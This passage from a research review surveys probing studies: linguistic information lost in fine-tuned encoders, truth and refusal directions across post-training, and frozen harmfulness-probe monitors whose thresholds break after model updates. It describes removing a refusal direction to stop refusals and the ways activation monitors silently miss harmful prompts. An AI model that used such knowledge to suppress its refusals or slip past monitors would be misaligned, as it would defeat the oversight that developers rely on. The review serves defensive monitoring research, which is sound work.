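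The losses are harder to attribute to pooling, since fine-tuning on SST-2 lowered probing scores with either method. In RoBERTa, it lowered the clause-order score more with averaged vectors (−3.8 points) than with the first token (−0.6).

### Differences between architectures

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, found much larger losses in other encoders. They fine-tuned three models on six GLUE tasks: BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which is pretrained by predicting tokens in shuffled orders. Their linear probes labelled individual words with parts of speech, phrase boundaries and categories of meaning.

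After fine-tuning, BERT's probe scores were mostly stable up to layer 9 and then fell by amounts that depended on the task. In RoBERTa and XLNet, scores began to fall around layer 5, and probe accuracy eventually dropped by more than 35% and 70%, respectively. But in each of these two models' best layer, the loss was under 2%. Probing only XLNet's last layer would therefore suggest that fine-tuning had removed its grammatical information, even though accuracy in its best layer barely changed.

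Durrani and colleagues also ranked all of a model's neurons by their importance to a part-of-speech probe. They then trained new probes on only the top 5% or the bottom 5%. With the top 5%, accuracy stayed at 94.7% or higher in every tuned model. The bottom 5% show how much spare information the rest of the network holds:

| Accuracy from the bottom 5% of neurons | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
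| Untuned | 94.9% | 95.3% | 91.2% |
| Tuned on sentence similarity (STS) | 94.6% | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Tuned on sentiment (SST-2) | 94.2% | 60.4% | 35.2% |
| Tuned on matching questions to answers (QNLI) | 94.6% | 84.3% | 10.3% |

Before fine-tuning, nearly any part of the network held enough information to identify parts of speech. Afterwards, RoBERTa and XLNet held this information in fewer places, and more of the most important neurons were in the lower layers. Durrani and colleagues describe this as information moving to lower layers. A simpler reading is that the lower layers already held it and only the copies in the upper layers weakened. Ranking neurons across the whole network would then place more lower-layer neurons near the top, even if the lower layers had not changed.

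They also removed layers from the models. Without its top six layers, RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 86.4% to 84.4%, and without its bottom six it fell to 61.6%. BERT lost much less when its bottom six were removed (84.0% to 78.4%), which they attribute to its upper layers still holding linguistic information. But removing the bottom layers also gives the upper ones input unlike any they received in pretraining, and this may simply hurt RoBERTa more than BERT.

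### The number of updates

Durrani and colleagues found that fine-tuning on sentence similarity, textual entailment (RTE) or paraphrase detection (MRPC) preserved linguistic information in the upper layers, while fine-tuning on SST-2, QNLI or MNLI did not. They suggested that the first three tasks rely more on linguistic information. But RTE has about 2,500 training examples and MRPC 3,600, compared with 67,000 for SST-2 and 393,000 for MNLI, so dataset size could also explain the difference.

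Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) tested this in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* by fine-tuning BERT-base for five epochs on full datasets and on smaller samples. Before fine-tuning, the model's last layer scored 83.2% on the swapped-word probe. The table shows the change in percentage points after fine-tuning.

| Tuning task | Full size | Full dataset | 7,000 examples | 1,000 examples |
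|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 364,000 | −29.1 | −5.7 | −3.0 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 393,000 | −19.5 | −8.8 | −3.1 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 67,000 | −5.8 | −4.9 | −3.2 |
| Acceptability (CoLA) | 8,500 | +6.2 | +6.1 | +4.9 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,600 | −3.9 | – | −2.3 |

After tuning on all of QQP, the last layer scored 54.1%, about the same as layer 2 of the untuned model. Tuning changed layer 2's score by only about 2 points.

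A larger dataset brings both more varied examples and more weight updates. To separate the two effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues trained on the small samples for as many updates as one pass over the full dataset takes, which meant about 52 passes over 7,000 QQP examples. The probing scores then differed from those of the full dataset by at most 3 points in any layer they tested, so the number of updates mattered much more than variety.

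They also argue that the choice of task matters little once the datasets are equal in size. Their results only partly support this. With 7,000 examples, the effect on the swapped-word probe ranged from −8.8 points for MNLI to +6.1 for CoLA, a task in which word order often decides the answer. Task and dataset size also vary together in Mosbach and colleagues' comparison, in which the models received about 2,100 updates on SST-2 and 800 on CoLA.

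In *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021) tracked how BERT's syntactic information changed during fine-tuning. They saved ten checkpoints per epoch for three epochs, repeated each run with five seeds, and applied the structural probe, which recovers parse trees, to layer 7. Tuning on parsing improved the probe's score within the first few checkpoints, and the gain lasted. Tuning on part-of-speech tagging lowered the score throughout. Tuning on semantic roles lowered it by about 12 points almost at once, while question answering and paraphrase detection caused slower, smaller losses.

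They regard this as evidence against Merchant and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning is conservative. The two studies broadly agree on parsing and question answering, the tasks they share, and the largest losses come from tasks that Merchant and colleagues didn't use for tuning. Part-of-speech tagging causes a loss even though it is a grammatical task, because a tagger doesn't need the whole syntax tree. Most English words have a preferred tag, and neighbouring words resolve the remaining ambiguity.

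Fine-tuning an encoder on a task that makes syntax useless doesn't remove all of its syntactic information. In *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, Gauthier and Levy (2019) fine-tuned BERT to predict words in scrambled text. BERT's structural-probe scores worsened steadily, but it kept some syntactic information.

### What a classifier misses

Probes can reach the same accuracy on activations that are arranged very differently. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) measured the arrangement with a method from their earlier paper, *DirectProbe* (2021). It groups labelled activation vectors into clusters so that all points in a cluster share a label and the regions the clusters span don't overlap. If the "yes" points form a ring around the "no" points, for example, the method has to split the ring into several clusters, because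 the region spanned by the whole ring would include its centre. One cluster per label means that a linear classifier can separate the labels, and more clusters mean a more tangled arrangement.

One study fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 to 110 million parameters, on five tasks. In the smallest model, tuning on part-of-speech tagging cut the number of clusters in the representations from 3,936 to 20, while the accuracy of a classifier with hidden layers rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%. The classifier could already predict most labels from the original, more complex arrangement, so its accuracy changed little even though the arrangement became much simpler.

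In BERT-base, the labels for four of the tasks were already linearly separable before tuning, so Zhou and Srikumar measured the gap between label clusters, using the widest band that a linear classifier can fit between them. Tuning widened the gaps, although the training objective doesn't require this. Larger activations alone don't explain the wider gaps, because the clusters moved in different directions and by different amounts. The relative distances between labels stayed fairly similar to those in the untuned model, with a correlation above 0.5 even in the upper layers.

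Tuning on one task can also narrow the gaps for another. They tested this with the function of prepositions, such as whether "for" marks a purpose or a length of time:

| BERT-base tuned on | Average change in a label's distance to its nearest neighbour | Accuracy on preposition function |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 87.8% |
| preposition function | +5.29 | 89.6% |
| preposition role, a related task | +1.02 | 88.5% |
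| part-of-speech tagging | −1.68 | 83.2% |

A part-of-speech tagger has to put all prepositions under one label, so tuning pulls them together, and each of the 40 function labels ended up closer to its nearest neighbour. The labels remained linearly separable in the examples analysed, but the smaller gaps made it harder for a classifier to generalise to new sentences. Separability is only weak evidence that no information was lost, because in BERT's 768 dimensions a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of a thousand points.

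### Forgetting or rearrangement

As in pretraining, a lower probing score after fine-tuning could mean that the encoder has lost linguistic information or only rearranged it. Mosbach and colleagues left this question open for their results. Three kinds of evidence help distinguish the two explanations.

*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) compares probes trained before fine-tuning with probes retrained after it. The probes predict which of 34 semantic classes a word belongs to in context, such as whether "Apple" is a company or a food. At layer 11 of untuned BERT, F1 was 0.835. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, the old probes scored 0.072 at that layer and the retrained ones 0.735. Retraining recovered 87% of the drop, so most of the drop came from information being rearranged, not lost. The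 remaining 0.1 could be a real loss at that layer.

A probe retrained on the fine-tuned encoder can adjust to any rearrangement of the information that a classifier of its kind can undo. The other studies all retrained their probes, so such rearrangement can't explain the losses they found. It could entirely explain the result of Mosbach and colleagues' other test, which attached BERT's original word-prediction layer to the fine-tuned encoder without retraining it. The layer predicted masked words less accurately than before, especially after fine-tuning on SST-2. The errors arose mainly in the encoder's last layers, since restoring the original versions of those layers reduced them.

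Part-of-speech information that fine-tuning removes from XLNet's top layers is still readable in lower layers, so it is lost only to those who use the final vectors alone. Tests of factual knowledge also need to cover all layers. Wallat (2021), in *BERTnesia*, tested every layer of BERT on LAMA's fill-in-the-blank questions and found that the intermediate layers contributed 17 to 60% of all the facts. Versions tuned for ranking, question answering and entity recognition had lost some facts, and how many depended on the objective and the training data.

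The third kind comes from further tuning. Mehrafarin and colleagues tuned BERT on SST-2 and then on CoLA, and its probe scores came to resemble those of a model tuned only on CoLA. When they tuned it on QQP and then on the much smaller MRPC, the scores stayed near their low QQP level. This doesn't show that QQP had erased the information, because the model gains little on MRPC from representing word order, and MRPC's 3,600 examples allow few updates. CoLA, by contrast, could have taught word order from scratch. A better test would compare how quickly a tuned model and an untrained one learn the property. Faster learning in the tuned model would suggest that some of the information had survived.

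In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small decoder on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that. The model recovered French immediately if they reintroduced it before the deterioration began, but relearned it much less easily afterwards.

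In experiments with an artificial grammar, they traced the slow deterioration to random variation between training batches. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance proportional to η · t, where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. If the direction varies at random, the distance is proportional to η · √t. Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time a consistent push needs to move the weights a given distance, and quadruple the time random drift needs. The time the model's output took to change followed the first rule, and the time its representations took to deteriorate followed the second.

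This could explain why the losses Mehrafarin and colleagues measured grew with the number of updates even when the examples were the same. Their experiments used a single learning rate, so their results can't separate drift from a steady push. Repeating the QQP runs at half the rate would separate the two. If drift is responsible, the model should need about four times as many updates to lose the same amount.

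### Newer encoders and low-rank tuning

Recent studies of other encoders partly confirm that fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers. *Seeds Before Objectives* (2026) fine-tuned w2v-BERT 2.0, a speech encoder with 580 million parameters, to transcribe Garhwali, an Indian language, and trained a linear transcription probe on several layers. Fine-tuning lowered the probe's word error rate by 9 points at layer 4 and by 53 points at layer 24. Because the probe and the fine-tuning used the same task, these results show which layers adapted to it but not what information they lost.

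The gain can also depend on the model. *Semantic Prosody in Machine Translation* (2025), a study of the connotations of passive sentences in English and Chinese, probed three translation models before and after fine-tuning. The average accuracy of the encoder probes rose by about 3% in mBART50 and barely changed in NLLB-600M and OPUS-MT.

Many developers now tune models with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares it with full fine-tuning on an encoder that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. Average accuracy over 15 seeds per method was 84.5% with LoRA and 84.1% with full fine-tuning, which were equivalent under the study's tests. An earlier round with different learning rates was inconclusive, so a comparison of probe scores would also need a suitable learning rate for each method.

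Equal task accuracy doesn't imply equal probe scores, since models tuned on different tasks can all perform well yet differ greatly in what linguistic information they lose. With LoRA, deleting the added weights restores the untuned encoder exactly, so the loss is never permanent, but the activations can still lose information while those weights are in use. Probing LoRA-tuned and fully fine-tuned models at every layer, after the same number of updates, would show whether LoRA preserves more.

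## Base models and their post-trained versions

A base model only continues text. Developers usually turn it into an assistant in three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example conversations with good replies.
2. Preference tuning trains it on pairs of replies to favour the better one. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).
3. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own replies and rewards those that pass a check, such as code that runs correctly.

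Ai2 publishes a checkpoint after each stage for its OLMo models, so researchers can probe post-training in the same way as pretraining. A refitted probe shows whether a property has become easier to read. A frozen probe, trained on the base model, shows whether an existing probe still works. The two are related:

frozen after − before = (refitted after − before) + (frozen after − refitted after)

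The first bracket is the change in readability. The second is the mismatch, which is how much worse the frozen probe does than a new one. A frozen probe can keep its score despite a growing mismatch if the property has become easier to read.

### Truth becomes easier to read

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei trained last-token probes on true and false statements for each stage of OLMo 3. The final 7B model is an ordinary assistant, and the final 32B model is a reasoning model. The table shows probe error.

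| Model and number of labels | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 1,000 labels | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.16 |
| 7B, one million labels | 0.111 | about 0.096 | about 0.096 | about 0.096 |
| 32B, 1,000 labels | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| 32B, one million labels | 0.072 | about 0.062 | about 0.062 | about 0.062 |

Post-training lowered the error at every number of labels, and most of the reduction came with SFT. The error fell by a quarter to a third with 1,000 labels, but by only about 14% with a million.

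Qwen2.5 gave a similar result at all seven sizes. With 100,000 labels, the Instruct models' error was 0.60 to 0.87 times that of the base models. According to the fitted label law, the 7B base model gets halfway to its lowest error after about 100 labels, and the 7B Instruct model after about 6. The figure of 6 is an extrapolation, because no probe was trained on fewer than 32 labels. Laws fitted to the base models overestimated the Instruct models' error in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average, so they need refitting for post-trained models.

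Some of this gain may come from where the probe reads. The last-token probe reads the end of the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is, just before the reply begins. Post-training trains a model extensively to prepare an answer at that position, while a base model has had little such training. Mosbach and colleagues suspected something similar in encoders, where fine-tuning seemed to gather into the first token information that other tokens already held. Wu and Wei could have tested this by running their all-token probe on the post-trained models, but they didn't.

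### Which directions carry over

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their SFT and Instruct versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. It covers knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence.

To find where a model holds a fact, Du and colleagues ran the model on a true statement and saved the activations. They then ran it on a matching false statement, replaced one activation with the saved one, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The resulting maps for Llama 3.1 base and Instruct correlated at 0.98 or higher on every dataset. These correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps. Moving activations from the base model into a tuned one almost always worked, while the reverse often failed. Tuned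 models can therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, but they also develop new ones.

The truthfulness direction was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, computed on five topics and tested on a sixth. Averaged over the six topics, the base model's probe was 93.2% accurate on the Instruct model, against 92.7% for the Instruct model's own probe. Adding the base model's direction to the tuned models' activations flipped their true-or-false answers about as well as adding their own directions did.

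The refusal direction transferred much less well. Du and colleagues computed it from harmful and harmless prompts, then removed it to prevent refusals or added it to cause them. The table shows the share of Llama 3.1 8B's replies that were refusals.

| Test | Model | Unchanged | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, direction removed | SFT | 99% | 79% | 99% |
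| Harmful prompts, direction removed | Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Harmless prompts, direction added | SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Harmless prompts, direction added | Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's refusal direction generally doesn't transfer to the post-trained models. The evidence is clear for the Instruct model but less so for the SFT model. Adding the base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, and removing even the SFT model's own direction barely reduced its refusals. The base and Instruct directions also had very low cosine similarity, but Du and colleagues chose the most effective layer and token position for each direction, so the two may come from different places in the network.

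The difference in confidence between the base and tuned models was harder to explain. Some last-layer neurons, called entropy neurons, raise or lower a model's confidence in its prediction without changing which word it ranks highest. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, so they can't account for the difference.

### Frozen and refitted probes

The refusal experiments test steering, whereas a probe only reads a model's activations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained a probe on each of four base models, one Llama 3.1 and three Qwen2.5, to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 in which the harmless ones contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the corresponding Instruct model and to a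 distilled model, which DeepSeek had trained on answers from its stronger R1 model.

The direction from harmless to harmful prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts not used to train the probe, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. Under distillation, 38 control directions built from unrelated labels turned by comparable amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness.

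To see how much a rotation should cost, suppose the probe's scores for each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the two averages are d′ spreads apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

and a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of d′. In the distilled Llama model, a refitted probe reached an AUROC of 0.930, which gives d′ = 2.09. The angle was 35.1 degrees, so the frozen probe should keep 82% of that, or 1.71, for an AUROC of 0.886. It actually reached 0.897. Across the four distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation. One likely reason is that activations can turn in directions the probe doesn't read, which leaves its scores unchanged. The angle is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

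Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a harder property through post-training with their assigned-task probe, which chooses among 25 tasks. Across the four stages of OLMo 2 7B, the number of prompts out of 400 that the model answered wrongly fell from 194 to 58 with SFT, then to 49 and 48 in the last two stages. The probe's accuracy improved alongside the model's answers, rising from 0.787 to 0.953 with SFT and then levelling off.

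When OLMo 3 7B was trained for 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning with rewards for code, its accuracy at recalling one of ten assigned tasks fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a held-out probe showed no trend. In a second measurement, a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while one refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. The two measurements differ on whether the refitted probe declined at all, and both come from a single run. Some of the files behind these post-training results are missing from the public release.

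The table applies the formula above to these studies.

| Update and property | Before | Refitted after | Frozen after | Change in readability | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to Instruct, truth, accuracy (Du and colleagues) | 0.895 | 0.927 | 0.932 | +0.032 | +0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Instruct, harmfulness, AUROC (Tsatsos) | 0.908 | 0.948 | 0.925 | +0.040 | −0.023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to distilled, harmfulness, AUROC (Tsatsos) | 0.908 | 0.930 | 0.897 | +0.022 | −0.033 |
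| OLMo 3 7B, reinforcement learning on code, assigned task, accuracy (Ravulapalli and Chadha) | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.714 | −0.072 | −0.078 |

In both harmfulness rows, better readability offset most or all of the loss from the mismatch. Someone who compared only the old probe's performance before and after the update might conclude that little had changed, although a new probe would do noticeably better.

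The large loss under reinforcement learning is surprising, because Tsatsos excluded models trained this way after finding that their activations were nearly identical to the base model's (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998). The models and the amount of training differ. A probe with 25 classes may also be more sensitive to small shifts than one with two, since it has many more boundaries that a shift could cross.

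### A good ranking with a broken threshold

Developers use probes as activation monitors, which flag a prompt when its score passes a threshold. A monitor can fail even when its AUROC stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained harmfulness probes, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then replaced the model with its successor. They ran 18 tests on 16 public updates. This table shows seven of them.

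| Update | AUROC | False alarms, as a multiple of the old rate | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to Instruct | 0.917 to 0.911 | 17.4 | 40% to 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to Instruct | 0.920 to 0.921 | 6.8 | 41% to 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to Instruct | 0.909 to 0.913 | 1.6 | 37% to 43% |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to SFT | 0.973 to 0.976 | 5.9 | 71% to 90% |
| OLMo 2 7B, SFT to DPO | 0.986 to 0.986 | 1.05 | 83% to 84% |
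| OLMo 2 7B, DPO to Instruct | 0.986 to 0.986 | 1.06 | 83% to 84% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 to 0.973 | 0.055 | 74% to 37% |

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one, but AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. In the first row, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts. The multiple in the table is an average over many random splits of the data, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates. The last row is more dangerous because the monitor raised fewer alarms and missed nearly two thirds of harmful prompts.

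A shift in the scores of harmless prompts explains most of this. If those scores have average μ and standard deviation s, and are roughly normal, the false-alarm rate at threshold T is

1 − Φ((T − μ) / s)

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average score for harmless prompts. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the gap shrinks to 1.03 and the false-alarm rate rises to 15%. The ranking and the AUROC don't change, because the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount. Changes in spread also affect the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim preregistered their prediction for 63 comparisons. In 90.5% of these, the shifts in average and spread together predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5, against 73% for the shift in average alone.

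The OLMo 2 rows fit the other evidence that SFT changes more than the later stages do. But the OLMo 2 base model was given plain text and its SFT version a chat template, so the format could account for part of the jump between them. The later OLMo 2 tests also used probes trained on the preceding stage, not on the base model. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study that carried frozen probes through all the post-training stages of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B. It also found that most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes was already present after SFT.

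### When to retrain a monitor

Ordinary fine-tuning of a finished assistant can degrade activation monitors more than these results suggest. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained four kinds of monitor on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct models, then tested them unchanged after 12 kinds of model update. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43%, and with QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantized model, in 54%. The share also depended on what the monitor detected, from 8% for telling unsafe requests from similar-sounding safe ones to 57% for personal information.

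None of Shire and Kim's 18 tests would count as a failure by Duan's criteria, and neither would any of their nine LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral 7B when results are averaged over probe seeds. Differences between the probes may explain much of the difference in results. Duan read only the last token at six fixed layers and trained each probe on at most about 600 prompts. Shire and Kim averaged over tokens, trained on 3,200 prompts, and used held-out data to choose the layer and a strong weight penalty. Also, nearly half of Duan's large drops were on personal information, which Shire and Kim didn't test.

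Retraining a probe on the new model usually works because the information is still there. In 42 of Duan's cases, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Sometimes a developer can repair the old probe without collecting new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, where "repaired" meant regaining half the lost AUROC or passing 0.70. The probe's threshold can still be wrong after mapping. Shire and Kim tried two such maps, and the more flexible one left the false-alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test.

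Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, but it can't fix a probe that has become worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. For Mistral 7B, the monitor caught 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update. The decision to retrain should therefore be made by comparing the frozen probe with a refitted one, using labelled prompts kept from the original training. The old probe needs replacing if the refitted one catches clearly more harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate, but a new threshold is enough if the two are close.

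To detect a problem, a developer has to run stored prompts through the new model and count how many pass the old threshold. Shire and Kim estimated the false-alarm rate from the average and spread of stored harmless scores. In 156 comparisons, this method detected 92% of harmful shifts in the threshold and correctly cleared 90% of the rest, while a rule based on drops in AUROC detected 2% of the harmful shifts. With 1,000 fresh harmless prompts, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 10, give or take 3, which is enough to detect a doubling of the rate but not a halving. With 5,000, it flags about 50, give or take 7, which is enough to detect both. The developer also needs stored harmful prompts to measure directly how many the monitor now misses.

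These checks make sense after any fine-tuning or new release, and a smaller sample is reasonable after quantization. Tracking the share of live prompts that the monitor flags is a weaker substitute, because that share also changes when users change what they ask.

Probes could also be built to need fewer repairs. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use an activation's similarity to the activations of a fixed set of anchor texts, instead of the activation itself. Rotating the whole activation space doesn't change these similarities. These probes held up better than standard ones when Qwen2.5 models were quantized and fine-tuned. In the Llama 3 family, a probe trained on a 1B model reached an AUROC of 0.948 on the 70B model, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained directly on the 70B model. The experiment used a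 multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, so it doesn't show that a harmfulness monitor, or its threshold, would transfer as well.

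## Decodable information and what the model does with it

A probe can show that a property is decodable from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test for a difference, researchers can train a probe for the right answer at each checkpoint and ask the model the same question. The probe often does better, possibly because the model has information it doesn't use. But the probe may instead have computed the answer from information about the input that the activations preserve, or the researchers may have measured the model's output too narrowly, for example by counting only its top-ranked answer.

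### Probes ahead of small transformers

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* compared probes with behaviour on tasks such as copying, addition and comparing numbers. At the last checkpoint before a model's accuracy settled at 50% or more, a linear probe on its final layer was more accurate than the model on every task. For example, the smallest model scored 49% on comparing two-digit numbers, and the probe scored 94%.

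The model's score counts only fully correct answers, while the probe's score counts individual tokens, and each letter is a token. The answers to the comparison task are "LESS", "GREATER" and, rarely, "EQUAL". A probe that guessed the first letter and then followed the spelling would get about 91% of the letters right, so the probe's 94% is weak evidence that the activations contain the result of the comparison. Copying gives better evidence. The smallest model copied no five-digit strings correctly, while the probe got 81% of the digits right, enough for about 35% of whole strings if its errors were independent.

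Some of these tasks, such as comparing numbers, also have a high step-0 baseline. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) recommends a second baseline, the score of a probe on the raw input.

### Binding across pretraining

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) first ran the binding test on finished models. Each prompt pairs nouns with action words from a pool of 25, and the model must give the word paired with one of the nouns. The pairs are new and random in every prompt, so neither the model nor the probe can learn the answer from the noun alone.

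Across 14 finished models, the probe predicted the right word in about 32% of the cases that the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight listed words at random. A control tested whether the probe decoded the pairing by keeping the list fixed and querying each noun in turn. A probe that detected only which words were present, or which came last, would score 12.5% on this control, but these probes averaged about 50%.

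Ravulapalli and Chadha then ran the probe on checkpoints from Pythia's pretraining, with six pairs per prompt and a baseline of 16.7%. Accuracy rose with training in the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B parameter models. The rank correlation between accuracy and training step, which is 1 if accuracy rises at every checkpoint, was 0.89, 1.00 and 0.96, respectively. The 160M and 410M models showed no significant trend, and their accuracy ended near or below the baseline.

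In the second implementation, the final Pythia-1.4B model answered 61% of prompts correctly, and the probe found the right word for 95% of the prompts the model got wrong. The probe was therefore much more accurate than the model at the end of training, but the estimated lag between the probe's onset and the model's was not significantly different from zero.

#### Repairing wrong answers

To test whether the probe's reading could change the model's answer, they added a vector to the activation. The vector pointed from the model's answer towards the probe's and was half as long as the activation vector. When the two answers agreed, they added nothing. In Pythia-1.4B this repaired 1.9% of failures early in pretraining and 66.8% at the end. In Pythia-6.9B it repaired 15.8% early and 51.1% at the end.

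The table gives the share of failures repaired in a set of saved runs, for each of three choices of direction. The early 1.4B figure differs slightly from the one above.

| Model | Step | Towards the correct answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
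| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

Pythia-1.4B already responded strongly to the correct direction by step 8,000, so most of the later improvement probably came from a better probe. On a separate set of prompts, the probe was right on 23% of those the model got wrong at both step 1,000 and step 8,000, then on 51% at step 32,000 and 83% at the end of training. Ravulapalli and Chadha are more cautious because the layer they steered changed between checkpoints and their files record only totals, not which failures had the right target. In Pythia-6.9B, the values in both columns kept growing.

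Steering can also make correct answers wrong. At step 8,000 it lowered Pythia-1.4B's accuracy over all prompts from 25.5% to 23.8%, but at the end of training it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. That gain shows that the model responds to the added direction, but it doesn't establish that the unmodified model relies on it.

### Information in the output scores

A model's answer is only the option with the highest score, and the other scores can hold information too. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample to the idea that a probe's success on errors proves that the output has lost something:

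- The correct answer Z is 0 or 1, equally often, and the final activation is simply Z.
- The model gives option 0 a score of 0 and option 1 a score of Z − 2.
- Option 1 therefore scores −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time.

A probe on the activation predicts the correct answer for all of these errors. But the score of option 1 is −1 exactly when the correct answer is 1, so the scores contain all the information that the activation does.

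More generally, if R is the final activation, S the scores and Ẑ the model's answer, then

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where H is the uncertainty about Z that remains, in bits. The values in the example are 0, 0 and 1. Comparing a probe with the model's answer compares the two ends of this chain, while the information missing from the scores is the difference between the first two terms.

Ravulapalli and Chadha estimated that difference in Pythia-1.4B by training one decoder on the final activation and another on the scores of the 25 action words. They tested both on prompts with new wording. On the final model's 193 errors, the decoders' log loss (the average negative log probability given to the right answer) differed by 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.16, so they detected no advantage for the final activation.

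The test was weak, though. The decoders named the right word for 14% of these errors using the activation and 18% using the scores, about the same as guessing at random among the six listed words. At step 1,000, the score decoder's loss was 1.8 lower than the activation decoder's, although the scores can't contain more information than the activation. The activation decoder probably overfitted, because it had 2,048 inputs and only about 500 training examples.

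Other work suggests that much of the apparent hidden knowledge is already in the models' output scores. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asked models whether a candidate answer was valid and ranked candidates by the gap between their scores for "yes" and "no". This gap alone reached 0.887 to 0.980. A probe added 0.076 in a 0.6B-parameter model but only 0.008 in an 8B model. The models' yes-or-no answers were poor because the cut-off was in the wrong place, and shifting it by a single constant fixed them.

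The gap between what a probe finds and what a model's output shows also depends on how a researcher reads the output. In *Inside-Out* (2025), a probe that scored answers to factual questions beat every method based on the model's output, by an average of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best of those methods was to ask the model whether an answer was true, which explains much of Llama's smaller gap. Ravulapalli and Chadha found something similar when models tracked a variable through Python programs. The value the probe recovered was often the model's second choice, and the probe did not beat the model's output scores in any of six models.

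### Locating a disturbed sentence

Researchers study introspection in language models by testing whether a model can report changes to its own activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 models nine short numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of every word in one of them, and asked the models which sentence had changed. They also used a linear probe on the last token's activations to identify the changed sentence. Chance accuracy was 11.1%.

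The main test added a vector four times as long as a typical activation at the first layer of the 32B model, and the probe read layer 24.

| Stage of pretraining | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

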